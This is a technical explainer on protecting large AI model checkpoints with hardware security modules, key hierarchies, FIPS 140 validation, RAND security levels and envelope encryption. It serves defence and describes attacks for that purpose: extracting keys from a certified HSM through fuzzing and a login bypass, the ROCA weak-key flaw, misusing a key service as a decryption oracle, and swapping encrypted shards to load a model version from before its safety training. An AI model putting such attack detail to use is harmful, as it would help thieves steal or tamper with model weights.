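# Hardware Security Modules and Key Hierarchies for Encrypting Large Model Checkpoints

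## Model checkpoints, encryption keys and the attackers they are meant to stop

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses cryptographic keys without revealing them in plaintext. Banks and certificate authorities have long used HSMs to guard small secrets. AI developers use them, directly or through a cloud service, to protect the much larger files that hold a trained model. Those files stay outside the HSM. The HSM holds a key that encrypts other keys, and those keys encrypt the files. This arrangement, called a key hierarchy, prevents some thefts but not others, and most of the engineering decisions in it depend on which thefts a developer worries about.

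### What a thief gains from a copy

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions or more. A checkpoint is a saved copy of these numbers, sometimes with extra data needed to resume training. Anyone who copies an unencrypted checkpoint can load it on machines other than its owner's.

According to RAND (2024), a US research organization, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things: computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its layers). The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees have to know it, and a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), compared with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's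 Gemini Ultra. These prices are old, but the gap between them makes theft attractive. A thief can also strip out the developer's safety training. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on data centers and model weights, ranks that harm well above the lost intellectual property.

### How large the files are

A checkpoint's size is its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reported that the download is about 1.56 TB in 96 files, most around 16 GB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also open-weight, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's file listing shows one file of 1.85 GB followed by a long run of 13.9 GB files, and a user's note on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, gives a total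 of 865 GB in 64 files.

Both models use a little over half a byte per parameter because their makers store most of the weights in 4-bit formats. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, which reproduces DeepSeek's model card, lists 4-bit numbers for the "expert" layers, which hold most of the parameters, and 8-bit numbers for most of the rest. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB at the older standard of 16 bits per parameter.

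A checkpoint's separate files are called shards. Splitting a checkpoint lets many machines read different parts at once, and if a transfer fails, only one shard has to be sent again instead of the whole model. Hosting services can also limit file size. 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* mentions a hard limit of 50 GB per file on Hugging Face.

The running example from here on is a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. Its checkpoint takes up 1 TB, in 200 shards of 5 GB. To serve users, the developer loads it onto 1,250 servers, each with 8 accelerators (the specialized chips that run the model). Every server reads the full checkpoint and splits the weights evenly across its accelerators, so each accelerator holds 125 GB. Plaintext weights therefore end up in the memory of all 1,250 servers.

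A checkpoint saved during training is much larger. For each weight, a common training setup stores the 2-byte value, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte values for the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to adjust the weight. That makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 7 TB for the running example, and developers save such checkpoints repeatedly during a training run. A thief who only wants to use the model needs just the 2-byte weights, which take up 1 TB.

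The thief also doesn't need all of the remaining terabyte, because the weights can be compressed. 42ailab describes two compressed versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, at 81 and 91 GB, or about 0.3 bytes per parameter. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will take a 4-bit copy, which would be 250 GB for the running example. Any defense that relies on the size of the weights should therefore assume a copy of 250 GB or less.

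### From the root key to the weights

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of 128 or 256 bits. Encrypting the checkpoint with a 256-bit key reduces the data that must stay secret from a terabyte to 32 bytes. However, every server that runs the model must obtain the key or have something else decrypt on its behalf.

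Plain encryption hides data but may not reveal tampering. Authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD) adds a short tag, computed from the key and the data, and decryption fails if anyone has changed a single bit. A developer can also bind unencrypted "associated data", such as the model's name and the shard number, to the ciphertext so that an attacker cannot swap shard 17 for shard 18 unnoticed. AEAD schemes also take a nonce, a value that must not repeat between encryptions under the same key. In the most widely used schemes, a repeat leaks information about both plaintexts.

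The key that encrypts the weights themselves is a data key. Storing it in the clear beside the checkpoint would defeat the purpose, so the developer wraps it, meaning that the developer encrypts it under another key. At the top of the hierarchy sits the root key, which stays inside the HSM:

```
root key    stays inside the HSM
   |        wraps
data key    32 bytes, stored only in wrapped form
   |        encrypts
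shard       5 GB of weights, stored as ciphertext
```

Storing the wrapped data key next to the ciphertext is called envelope encryption. To load a shard, a server sends the wrapped key to the HSM, gets back the unwrapped data key, and decrypts the 5 GB itself. Most developers reach the HSM through a key management service (KMS), a network service that performs key operations for authorized callers. The KMS checks each request against a key policy, which specifies which identities may use or administer a key and under what conditions.

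### Six attackers

How well the key hierarchy protects a checkpoint depends heavily on where the attacker starts. Six starting points cover most cases, and RAND's collection of real incidents includes a precedent for nearly all of them.

- A thief of disks or backups has the storage medium and nothing else. Masked robbers stormed a Chicago data center in 2007, and it was not the first raid there. Encryption works best here, provided that the keys were not on the same disks.
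- An outsider with storage access can read files over the network, usually because somebody configured the storage badly. Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data by accident in 2023. This attacker can copy all 200 shards and their wrapped keys, and still cannot read them.
- A holder of stolen credentials can pose as a legitimate user or server. One programmer who scanned PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, found 57 working Amazon cloud keys. If the stolen identity may call the KMS, the attacker has no need to steal the root key. The KMS becomes a decryption oracle, a system that decrypts whatever an accepted caller submits.
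- An insider has real permissions and knows where things are. RAND's experts gave bribing or persuading an employee a 60 to 80 percent chance of advancing a theft when the most capable criminal-level groups try it on an average technology company. That is a rough consensus of opinion and not a measurement, but it is high.
- A cloud operator controls the hardware under the developer's account. The attacker may be an employee of the provider, or someone who has broken into it, as Chinese spies did when they obtained a Microsoft signing key in 2023.
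- An intruder on a loading server runs code on one of the 1,250 machines that legitimately decrypt the weights. In 2024 security researchers described ShadowRay, an attack campaign aimed at AI workloads. By the time this intruder looks at memory, the server has already done the decryption.

Encryption alone is almost enough to stop the disk thief and the outsider. Whether it stops the other four attackers depends on who may request a key, which machine receives it, and what happens to the weights after decryption.

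### RAND's five security levels

A 2024 RAND study set out five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranked by the attackers each should withstand. Each level has a benchmark list of measures. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts and a catalog of 38 ways to steal model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should likely stop | What it adds for stored weights and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption of at least 128 bits |
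| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Encryption of at least 256 bits; all keys in a key management system; weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | A few centrally managed copies; dedicated machines for weights and keys |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
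| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Full network isolation or an HSM-like device built for machine learning; keys that nobody can recover if lost |

SL2 doubles the key length required at SL1. It also requires that keys be kept in a key management system, never in plaintext, and that using one require authentication. The second change matters more, because a 128-bit key is already too long to guess. It has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need some ten trillion years to try them all. Thieves instead find keys in configuration files and scripts, which the storage rule is meant to prevent. RAND applies the SL2 rule to every copy of the weights, including those that researchers make for their own experiments.

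SL3 adds insiders to the threat model, and encryption in storage no longer provides most of the protection. Machines that hold weights or encryption keys may not share hardware with less secure applications, or with other organizations "as is common in cloud providers". Read strictly, that rules out an ordinary shared cloud key service. Even authorized staff may not read the weights directly. They must work through restricted interfaces, and making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND would allow no more than 20 people to make copies.

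At SL4, hardware enforces the limits. All connections out of the protected area combined may carry only a small share of the weights' size per year. RAND gives 5 percent as an example and calls for more research on the number. In the running example, that is 50 GB a year, so a thief would need five years to move a 250 GB copy. RAND also suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory when setting such limits. That would cut the allowance to 5 GB a year, and the same theft would take 50 years. The experts argued heatedly over this measure, and some thought it both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

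SL4 also adds confidential computing, which uses processors that shield a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the shielded area and never leave it, and only audited, signed code may run there. This measure is meant to stop two of the six attackers, the cloud operator and the server intruder.

RAND presents the benchmarks as a calibration tool, not a standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmarks would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The scale has still caught on. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of around 40 people that wants US labs to have the option of SL5 by about 2028. In May 2025 she guessed that most frontier labs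 were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 measures. Labs do not publish this information, so her estimate rests on private contact with them, and it is now a year and a half old.

### Government advice on where to keep the keys

RAND asks for a key management system at SL2 but does not require an HSM. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organizations to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". It also recommends two-person control over access to the weights.

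The advice is voluntary and meant for organizations that run someone else's AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, such as a bank hosting a licensed model. Its reasoning about keys also applies to laboratories that train their own frontier models, although they are not the intended readers. In May 2025 most of the same agencies issued further guidance on securing the data that AI systems learn from and use, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) describes.

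The 2024 document's rule for archived releases is meant to stop someone who steals a backup from decrypting it. Organizations should make an encrypted copy of each release and store the keys, the file hashes or both in a separate vault or HSM, so that no single location gives access to both the encrypted model and the means to decrypt it.

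## What a hardware security module does and what FIPS 140 validation tests

Some HSMs are cards that plug into a server, and others are separate devices on the network. Vendors seldom publish prices, but *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (Bedrune and Campana, 2019) cites $9,500 to $29,500 for three unnamed models. Bedrune and Campana were security researchers at Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, and their talk mainly described how they had extracted every key from an HSM with a government certificate. A developer choosing where to keep a root key therefore needs to know how an HSM should protect the key and how much a certificate proves.

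### A root key from creation to erasure

An attacker who can predict the random bits that form a root key does not need to steal it. HSMs therefore contain a physical noise source. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the one in the HSMs behind its key management service, AWS KMS, in its *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024). The noise source supplies a 384-bit seed to a generator based on AES-256. The seed fills the generator's internal state, a 256-bit AES key and a 128-bit counter block. A new 256-bit key is the generator's next 256 bits of output, which no administrator chooses or sees.

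A developer can also generate a root key elsewhere and import it. *Certificate #4884* (2024), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued for the same module, gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. The HSM will protect an imported key, but it can't make a predictable key stronger or delete copies left on the machine that generated it.

Programs usually communicate with an HSM through PKCS #11, a standard set of commands. When a program creates a key, the HSM returns a handle, which refers to the key without containing its value. Bedrune and Campana explain that two attributes control whether the value can ever leave the HSM. A "sensitive" key can leave only when wrapped, meaning encrypted under another key, while a "not extractable" key cannot leave at all. A root key for checkpoints should have both settings. If it were only sensitive,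 a caller able to wrap it could do so under a key whose value they know, then unwrap it outside the HSM.

The servers in the running example need the root key only to unwrap data keys. The weights bypass the HSM, mainly for speed. AWS's module has a 25-gigabit network port, so sending the 1 TB checkpoint through it once would take 320 seconds. Repeating that for all 1,250 servers through one module would take more than four and a half days, even if the module could decrypt as fast as the port delivers data.

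General-purpose HSMs support many operations. PKCS #11 has only about 70 functions, but Bedrune and Campana counted 250 mechanisms, which are specific ways of carrying out those functions, including some the vendor added. Each mechanism adds code that processes outside input. AWS takes a narrower approach and lets only its own servers and staff, not its customers, send commands to the module.

Adding a device to the group that shares keys, or changing the list of administrators, is more dangerous than unwrapping because it could let an administrator undo every other protection. HSMs therefore let their owners require several signatures for such commands. AWS's *Internal communication security* describes how one operator signs the command and passes it to a second, who also signs it. The HSM then looks up both public keys, verifies the signatures and checks that the signers satisfy the rule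 for that command, such as "two members of this role". The HSM also stores these rules, and changing them requires a quorum too.

This hinders a lone insider among the HSM's operators, but not an insider at the AI developer whose server already has permission to unwrap keys, because everyday requests need no second signature.

A key that exists in only one device is lost if that device fails, so HSMs can copy keys to each other in encrypted form. The receiving module generates a key pair and publishes the public half. The sending module encrypts the root key so that only the matching private half, which stays inside the receiver, can decrypt it. An attacker who intercepts the backup gets only ciphertext, but an attacker could also try to make the sender accept a public key that belongs to an ordinary laptop, so the list of approved modules needs quorum protection too.

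Owners also replace root keys from time to time to limit how much data any one key can unlock. The HSM then re-encrypts only the data keys, leaving the terabyte of ciphertext as it is. If each of the 200 shards has its own 32-byte data key, that comes to 200 × 32 = 6,400 bytes. Because replacing the root key doesn't change the data keys themselves, someone who has already unwrapped one and copied its shard can still decrypt that shard.

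The last stage is erasure. AWS's module holds all its keys in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The module wipes the keys as soon as it detects physical tampering, and on any shutdown or reset. AWS can do this because other modules hold the same keys. The HSM that Ledger studied was validated at the same level, but it stored its keys permanently in flash memory, encrypted under a single key held in another component on the card.

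### How AWS KMS does this for many customers

A cloud provider has to give many customers their own root keys and keep those keys available when a device fails. AWS does this by storing them outside the HSMs in encrypted form, and only the HSMs hold the key that decrypts them. According to AWS, a customer's key exists in plaintext only inside an HSM and only while in use.

AWS's *Keys* defines the layers. AWS calls the customer's root key an HSM backing key. Above it sits a domain key, which a group of HSMs in one cloud region shares. Below it, the HSM derives further keys for particular uses:

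```
domain key         held only by the HSMs of one domain
   |               encrypts
HSM backing key    the customer's root key, 256 bits
   |               derives
derived key        computed inside the HSM when needed
   |               encrypts
data key           32 bytes, stored wrapped beside the shard
```

The derivation uses HMAC-SHA-256, a keyed hash function with a 256-bit output. The derived key is

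K = HMAC-SHA-256(backing key, counter ‖ context)

where ‖ means joining two strings, the counter is a 32-bit number, and the context distinguishes one derived key from another. One evaluation yields exactly the 256 bits that an AES-256 key needs. The function is one-way, so K does not reveal the backing key.

When a server in the running example loads a shard, the request passes through these steps:

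1. The server sends the wrapped data key to a KMS host, an ordinary AWS server that faces the network, over an encrypted connection.
2. AWS's identity and access system checks who is asking and whether the key policy allows it.
3. The host passes the request to an HSM, along with the customer's backing key in encrypted form.
4. The HSM decrypts the backing key with the domain key, derives K, and unwraps the data key.
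5. The HSM returns the data key, encrypted for the host. The host decrypts it and sends it to the customer's server.

In AWS's design, the host and the HSM protect their exchange with a session key that works with every HSM in the domain. The host first carries out a signed key exchange with one HSM, which generates the session key and returns two encrypted copies of it. The host can decrypt one copy. The other is a token encrypted under the domain key, which the host attaches to every later command. Any other HSM in the domain can decrypt the token and respond without a new key exchange. The token expires after a set period, and the host must then negotiate again.

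In step 5, a data key is briefly in plaintext on a machine outside the HSM, which the phrase "HSM-backed" can obscure. AWS states that these sessions carry "cleartext data keys" back to the hosts, where the customer's encrypted connection ends. Of the six attackers, this concerns the cloud operator. An operator who took over a KMS host could not read a root key, but could read the data keys passing through that host and decrypt stolen shards with them.

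The domain key is the most valuable secret in the arrangement because it can decrypt every customer's backing key in the domain. AWS's *Domains and domain state* explains how the HSMs share it without communicating directly. To add a module, for example, a quorum of operators signs a command to one HSM. That HSM produces a new signed description of the domain, which lists the members, operators and rules and contains the domain keys encrypted to each member's public key. Nothing changes until the operators send a second command, with the new description attached, to every listed HSM. Each one checks the signatures against the rules it already has, decrypts the domain keys and adopts the new state.

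AWS replaces the domain key every day and re-encrypts the existing backing keys under the new one. Retired domain keys remain available only for decryption, and the HSMs delete them after a limited number of days. A thief who copied the encrypted backing keys would need the domain key that encrypted them, which the HSMs would soon delete.

This protocol is complicated, and an error in it would expose everyone at once. Campagna, Cohen and colleagues, from AWS and several European research institutions, therefore proved that it securely implements an idealized encryption service, given standard cryptographic assumptions. They checked the proof with EasyCrypt, a program for verifying cryptographic arguments, and described it as the largest EasyCrypt development up to then. FIPS validation does not require such a proof. The proof covers the protocol's design, so an HSM that follows the protocol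 can still have a memory bug in its firmware.

### The four levels of FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules. A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its module. The laboratory sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US and Canadian governments run jointly, and the program issues a certificate. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes from FIPS 140-2.

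| Level | Physical protection | Who can give commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production parts | Anyone with access; no login required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Operators who prove that they hold a role |
| 3 | Detection of attempts to open the module, and a response such as erasing keys | Operators who each prove an individual identity |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Operators who prove an identity with more than one factor |

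For a root key, the most important difference is between Level 2 and Level 3. A seal on a Level 2 device shows the owner afterwards that somebody opened it, while a Level 3 device should destroy the keys before the intruder reaches them. Level 4 is for places without guards or locked rooms, although some owners also use it in places that have them. Bedrune and Campana mention that the keys for the root zone of the internet's domain name system are stored in a Level 4 HSM.

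AWS KMS ran on Level 2 modules from 2017 until May 2023, when AWS (2023) announced that the modules had reached Level 3. Before that, customers who needed Level 3 had to rent dedicated HSMs through a separate service, AWS CloudHSM.

The laboratory grades a module separately in about a dozen areas, and the lowest grade sets the overall level, excluding any areas marked "not applicable." AWS's module is rated Level 3 in nine areas and "not applicable" in three, including non-invasive security. Non-invasive attacks leave the case intact and deduce keys from measurements of timing, power use or radio emissions. The overall Level 3 rating on this certificate therefore doesn't cover such attacks. A cloud operator, unlike an outsider, can get close enough to an HSM in a guarded data center to measure its emissions.

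Some of the numerical requirements are also modest. A random login attempt must have less than a one in a million chance of success, and all the attempts possible within a minute must have a combined chance of less than one in 100,000. AWS's module accepts only digital signatures for login. Even at 2^32 attempts per second, AWS calculates a chance of 60 × 2^32 / 2^112 = 15 / 2^78 per minute, or about 5 × 10^-23, so guessing is not a practical attack. These numbers don't measure the risk of a flaw in the code that checks the signatures, which would be far more useful to an attacker.

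### What a certificate covers

Every validation starts with a defined boundary around the module. The boundary is the metal case for AWS's HSM and the card itself for a plug-in card, which leaves out the server that holds the card. Neither certificate covers the key policy, the program that sends the commands, or the servers that receive the data keys. A developer can therefore use a Level 3 HSM with a key policy that lets every employee decrypt the weights.

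The validation also gives no assurance about some parts inside the case. AWS's module includes a management controller, the kind of component that lets staff switch a server on remotely. The controller uses some weak older algorithms, such as HMAC-MD5. AWS claims no security for these algorithms and states that the controller operates completely independently of the rest of the module.

A certificate also applies only to the hardware and firmware versions that it lists. Certificate #4884 is for hardware 3.0 with firmware 1.8.104. On November 28, 2026, NIST's *IUT List* of modules under test in laboratories still included two newer AWS firmware versions: 2.2.0, listed since April 2025, and 2.4.0, listed since May 2026 on both hardware 3.0 and a new hardware 4.0. Because fixing a flaw in firmware creates a new version, the owner may have to choose for a while between firmware with a certificate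 and firmware with the fix. For a root key that protects model weights, the fix is the better choice unless a contract or regulation forbids it.

The queue makes the gap longer. NIST's *Modules In Process List* listed 181 submissions on November 30, 2026, and one storage device had been waiting since August 2025 for its review to begin.

NIST stopped accepting new modules for FIPS 140-2 validation in April 2022, and under its schedule, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a "historical" list in September 2026 (the schedule gives both the 21st and the 22nd). Government buyers can keep historical modules in existing systems but should not build new systems on them. This change in status does not affect how the devices work. An AI developer without government contracts has no legal duty to replace one, though it should ask whether the vendor still fixes the firmware.

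The main cloud services on which developers might store a root key have moved to the new standard:

| Service | Module | Level | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | AWS's own HSM, certificate #4884 | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | November 18, 2024 to November 17, 2026 |
| Azure Key Vault and Azure Managed HSM | Marvell LiquidSecurity, certificate #4703 | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | June 6, 2024 to June 5, 2029 |

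The AWS certificate was an interim validation, valid for two years instead of five, and it has passed its end date. On November 30, three AWS KMS submissions were still in NIST's process, two in review and one awaiting resubmission. Unless NIST has extended the old certificate or issued another, AWS KMS now has no current certificate. The lapse would be administrative and wouldn't indicate a new weakness, but customers whose contracts require a current certificate should check.

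Microsoft buys its modules from the chip company Marvell, which quotes a Microsoft vice president confirming that they power both Azure services. NIST's *Certificate #4703* covers four hardware versions of Marvell's card. Like AWS's certificate, it marks non-invasive security as not applicable. Encryption Consulting also lists AWS CloudHSM, the dedicated service, at FIPS 140-3 Level 3.

### How Ledger extracted the keys from a certified HSM

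Bedrune and Campana attacked an HSM card that had FIPS 140-2 Level 3 validation and components set in epoxy. They assumed an attacker who can run commands on the server that holds the card but has no password for the HSM. An HSM should protect its keys even from such an attacker, who in the running example would be someone who broke into the machine that all key requests pass through.

Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes how researchers first examined an HSM card of their own. The vendor let customers load custom modules, and the researchers used this feature to install a command shell and a debugger. The card ran a Linux kernel from 2009 and did not check the integrity of its software when it started. The process that handled messages from outside had full administrator rights, and the software had none of the usual hardening that makes bugs difficult to exploit.

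Next they looked for bugs with a fuzzer, a program that sends many slightly corrupted inputs and checks for crashes. They made the inputs by randomly changing bytes in the vendor documentation's examples, which covered every PKCS #11 command. They concentrated on commands that didn't require a login. The fuzzer found about 14 flaws, all memory errors. One was a type confusion, in which the software treats one kind of data as another, and it let them run their own code on the HSM without a password.

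The HSM had no command shell and no network connection of its own, so the researchers could not control it in the usual ways. Instead, they used their code to alter the login function and logged in as administrator without a valid password. They then used the vendor's own tools to install a malicious module that copied the whole flash memory and retrieved the single key that encrypted the secrets there. With that key, they could decrypt all the secrets using another computer.

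A thief who did this to a checkpoint's root key could unwrap every data key offline, and the HSM would have no record of it.

The researchers also found a logical flaw in how the HSM checked signatures on firmware updates. The flaw let them install a backdoor that survived later updates and made the HSM's random numbers predictable, so an attacker could work out any key generated afterward.

Ledger reported the flaws to the vendor, which released a fix. Ledger did not name the vendor, but CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) reports that the manufacturer, Gemalto, identified the model on June 10, 2019 as the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, concluded that validation is not sufficient to make an HSM secure. It also worried that, because a firmware update would not remove the backdoor, HSMs already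 in service might contain something similar.

In November 2019, five months after Gemalto's confirmation, the same model received a Level 3 certificate for two firmware versions. NIST now lists *Certificate #3564* as historical, which it attributes to a change in the rules on key agreement unrelated to Ledger's discoveries.

Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, argued that Entrust's competing nShield HSMs were safe because they accept only signed software, refuse to go back to older firmware with known flaws, and run customers' code in a separate environment without administrator rights. Entrust also keeps its PKCS #11 library on the server, outside the HSM, so that a memory error in the library would not give an attacker code execution on the HSM. This is a vendor's assessment of its own product, but it is a useful list of things to ask any vendor about,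 because a FIPS level does not cover them. Independent evidence is scarce because, as Ledger points out, few security teams examine these devices, which are expensive and sit in locked rooms.

### A flaw in certified key generation

A certified device can also fail without a break-in, by generating weak keys. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), describes such a case, known as ROCA. A software library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated weak keys for RSA, a public-key cipher whose security rests on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. The library was in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, including identity cards and security chips in computers.

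To save time, the library generated only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and k and a are random. Far fewer primes have this form than an attacker would otherwise have to consider. The researchers needed only the public key to recover the private one, at a worst-case cost of under 100 years on one processor core for a 2048-bit key. That is about five weeks on 1,000 cores. The weak keys encrypted and signed normally, so nobody would have noticed a problem by using them.

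Infineon released corrected firmware, and manufacturers updated or replaced their devices. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards until their holders could renew them.

ROCA does not affect an AES root key, which is a string of random bits. But AWS's HSMs generate RSA key pairs so that customers can encrypt a root key before importing it. If those pairs had a flaw like ROCA, someone who had recorded the import could recover the root key years later.

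### Level 3 as a minimum

Without FIPS 140 validation, a buyer has only the vendor's word that the cipher works correctly, that the random numbers have a real source, and that the case reacts when someone opens it. The laboratory checks these things, and mistakes in them are common enough in unexamined products to justify validation. NIST tells US federal agencies to treat data encrypted with non-validated cryptography as unprotected. AWS argues that validated encryption helps customers comply with rules on health records, payment cards and government data, even where those rules do not mention FIPS 140.

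These arguments support requiring Level 3 when buying an HSM, but not using it to estimate how much effort it takes to break one. Ledger's two researchers used a test card and a fuzzer to get past a Level 3 module from the server side, where an intruder at an AI developer is most likely to be. They needed no drill or microscope, and the module's epoxy was irrelevant to the attack. Evaluations that include attempts to find vulnerabilities help somewhat. Surdhar cites one under Common Criteria for Entrust's firmware, though the chips with the ROCA flaw had also passed Common Criteria.

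A higher level would not close this gap, since Level 4 mainly strengthens physical protection. That protection would be most useful against an attacker with time alone beside the device, such as a corrupt data center employee. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* mentions a separate product line, announced in October 2025, designed for Level 4 physical protection.

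*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. It requires at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for network encryptors, the devices that encrypt traffic between an AI developer's sites. This is deliberately stricter than the US government's rules for cloud services, which require validation but not Level 3. The draft does not set a FIPS level for the HSMs that hold root keys. For keys inside AI accelerators, it calls for a dedicated secure element that the host computer cannot read.

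The draft leaves open whether Level 3 is enough against such an opponent. The alternative is equipment that the US National Security Agency has certified as Type 1. The draft describes this as a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get the equipment. The draft requires two encryptors in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

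A developer could apply the same idea to root keys by wrapping each data key twice, under HSMs from two vendors. An attack like Ledger's would then remove only one layer. But a second key service would have to be running whenever a server loads the model, and losing either root key would make the checkpoint unreadable.

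## How envelope encryption protects a checkpoint, step by step

Servers have to hold data keys because a key service would take too long to encrypt and decrypt the weights itself. The weights would take time to pass through the HSM's network port, and the service also limits the size of each request. AWS KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes per call to its direct encryption command, according to AWS's reference page *Encrypt*. The 1 TB checkpoint would therefore need 10^12 / 4,096, or about 244 million calls. At the lowest default quota that AWS lists for such operations, 10,000 a second, encrypting one copy would take 6.8 hours. AWS (2024) raised the quota to 100,000 a second in three large regions, which would cut that to 41 minutes. All 1,250 servers also have to decrypt the checkpoint, which would take 35 days even at the higher rate.

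With envelope encryption, the KMS handles only the data keys. If each shard has its own key, loading the model on every server requires 200 × 1,250 = 250,000 KMS calls, which take 25 seconds at the lower quota. But the data keys have to leave the HSM, which makes the machines that receive them worth attacking.

### Writing the checkpoint

A training server with a finished shard in memory goes through five steps:

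1. The server sends the KMS a GenerateDataKey request, which names the root key and the length of the data key.
2. An HSM produces 32 random bytes and wraps them under the root key. The KMS returns the data key in both plaintext and wrapped form.
3. The server encrypts the 5 GB shard with the plaintext data key, using an authenticated cipher.
4. The server uploads the ciphertext. It stores the wrapped key in the shard's header or in a manifest, a small file that lists all the shards of the checkpoint.
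5. The server erases the plaintext data key from its memory.

According to AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, the random bytes have no relation to the caller or the root key, so nobody can recompute a lost data key. AWS's *Generate data keys* states that the KMS does not store or track data keys after returning them, so it has no copy either. If the developer loses a wrapped key, the shard can't be decrypted, even though the root key is safe in its HSM.

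The wrapped keys are small enough to copy widely. In AWS's sample response, a wrapped 32-byte key is 167 bytes, or about 33 KB for all 200 shards.

A related command, GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext, returns only the wrapped form of a data key, so a machine can distribute keys without handling them in plaintext. A coordinating server could use it to prepare 200 wrapped keys and send one to each training server, which would then call the KMS to unwrap it. If the coordinator had no permission to unwrap keys, an intruder there would obtain only wrapped ones.

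The choice between header and manifest affects how programs load the model and what a copied file reveals. Many models use the Safetensors file format, in which a readable header lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), and the rest of the file holds the weights themselves. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted version of this format, notes that encrypting the header too stops programs from loading single tensors on demand. Leaving the header readable avoids this problem and provides a natural place for the wrapped key. However, anyone who copies the file can then read the names and shapes of the layers, which is much of the architecture that a thief needs to run the model.

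Wrapped keys are easier to update in a manifest than in file headers. Checkpoints are usually kept in object stores, which generally replace whole files, so changing 167 bytes in a header can require rewriting 5 GB. With a manifest, the developer can replace all 200 wrapped keys by writing one small file, but should keep several copies of it.

### Loading the checkpoint

Each of the 1,250 servers reverses the process. It reads the manifest, downloads a shard and has the KMS unwrap the shard's data key. The server then decrypts the shard, checks the authentication tags, moves the weights to its accelerators and erases the data key.

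The secrets are then distributed as follows:

| Machine | While writing or loading | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | Root key and, briefly, the data key | Root key |
| KMS host | Data key, briefly | Neither key |
| Storage service | Ciphertext and wrapped keys | Ciphertext and wrapped keys |
| Training server | Plaintext weights and data key | Plaintext weights, while training continues |
| Loading server | Data key and plaintext weights | Plaintext weights, while the model runs |

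Erasing each data key is worthwhile even on a server that keeps the plaintext weights in memory for weeks, because the keys are much easier to smuggle out than the weights. A limit on outgoing traffic might catch a 250 GB compressed copy of the weights, but no practical limit would stop all 200 data keys, which total 6,400 bytes. A thief who already had the ciphertext, perhaps from a badly configured storage account, could then decrypt it elsewhere.

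Erasing a data key from memory is also difficult in Python, which most training code uses, because a program has little control over how many copies of a value remain. Code that handles data keys is better written in a language that lets it overwrite them.

### Binding each key to its place

So far, nothing ties a wrapped key to a particular shard. An attacker who can write to the storage service but can't call the KMS can therefore put shard 18 in shard 17's place by moving both its ciphertext and its wrapped key. The key and ciphertext match, so every check passes and the server loads shard 18 as shard 17. If the attacker moved only the ciphertext, the server would decrypt it with shard 17's data key and the authentication check would fail.

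A model with its layers in the wrong order would probably produce nonsense, and somebody would notice. A more careful attacker would replace all 200 pairs with those from an earlier version of the same model, saved before its safety training. The resulting model would work well but lack the later version's safeguards. The same encryption can prevent this attack with almost no extra work, even though the attack doesn't involve stealing the weights.

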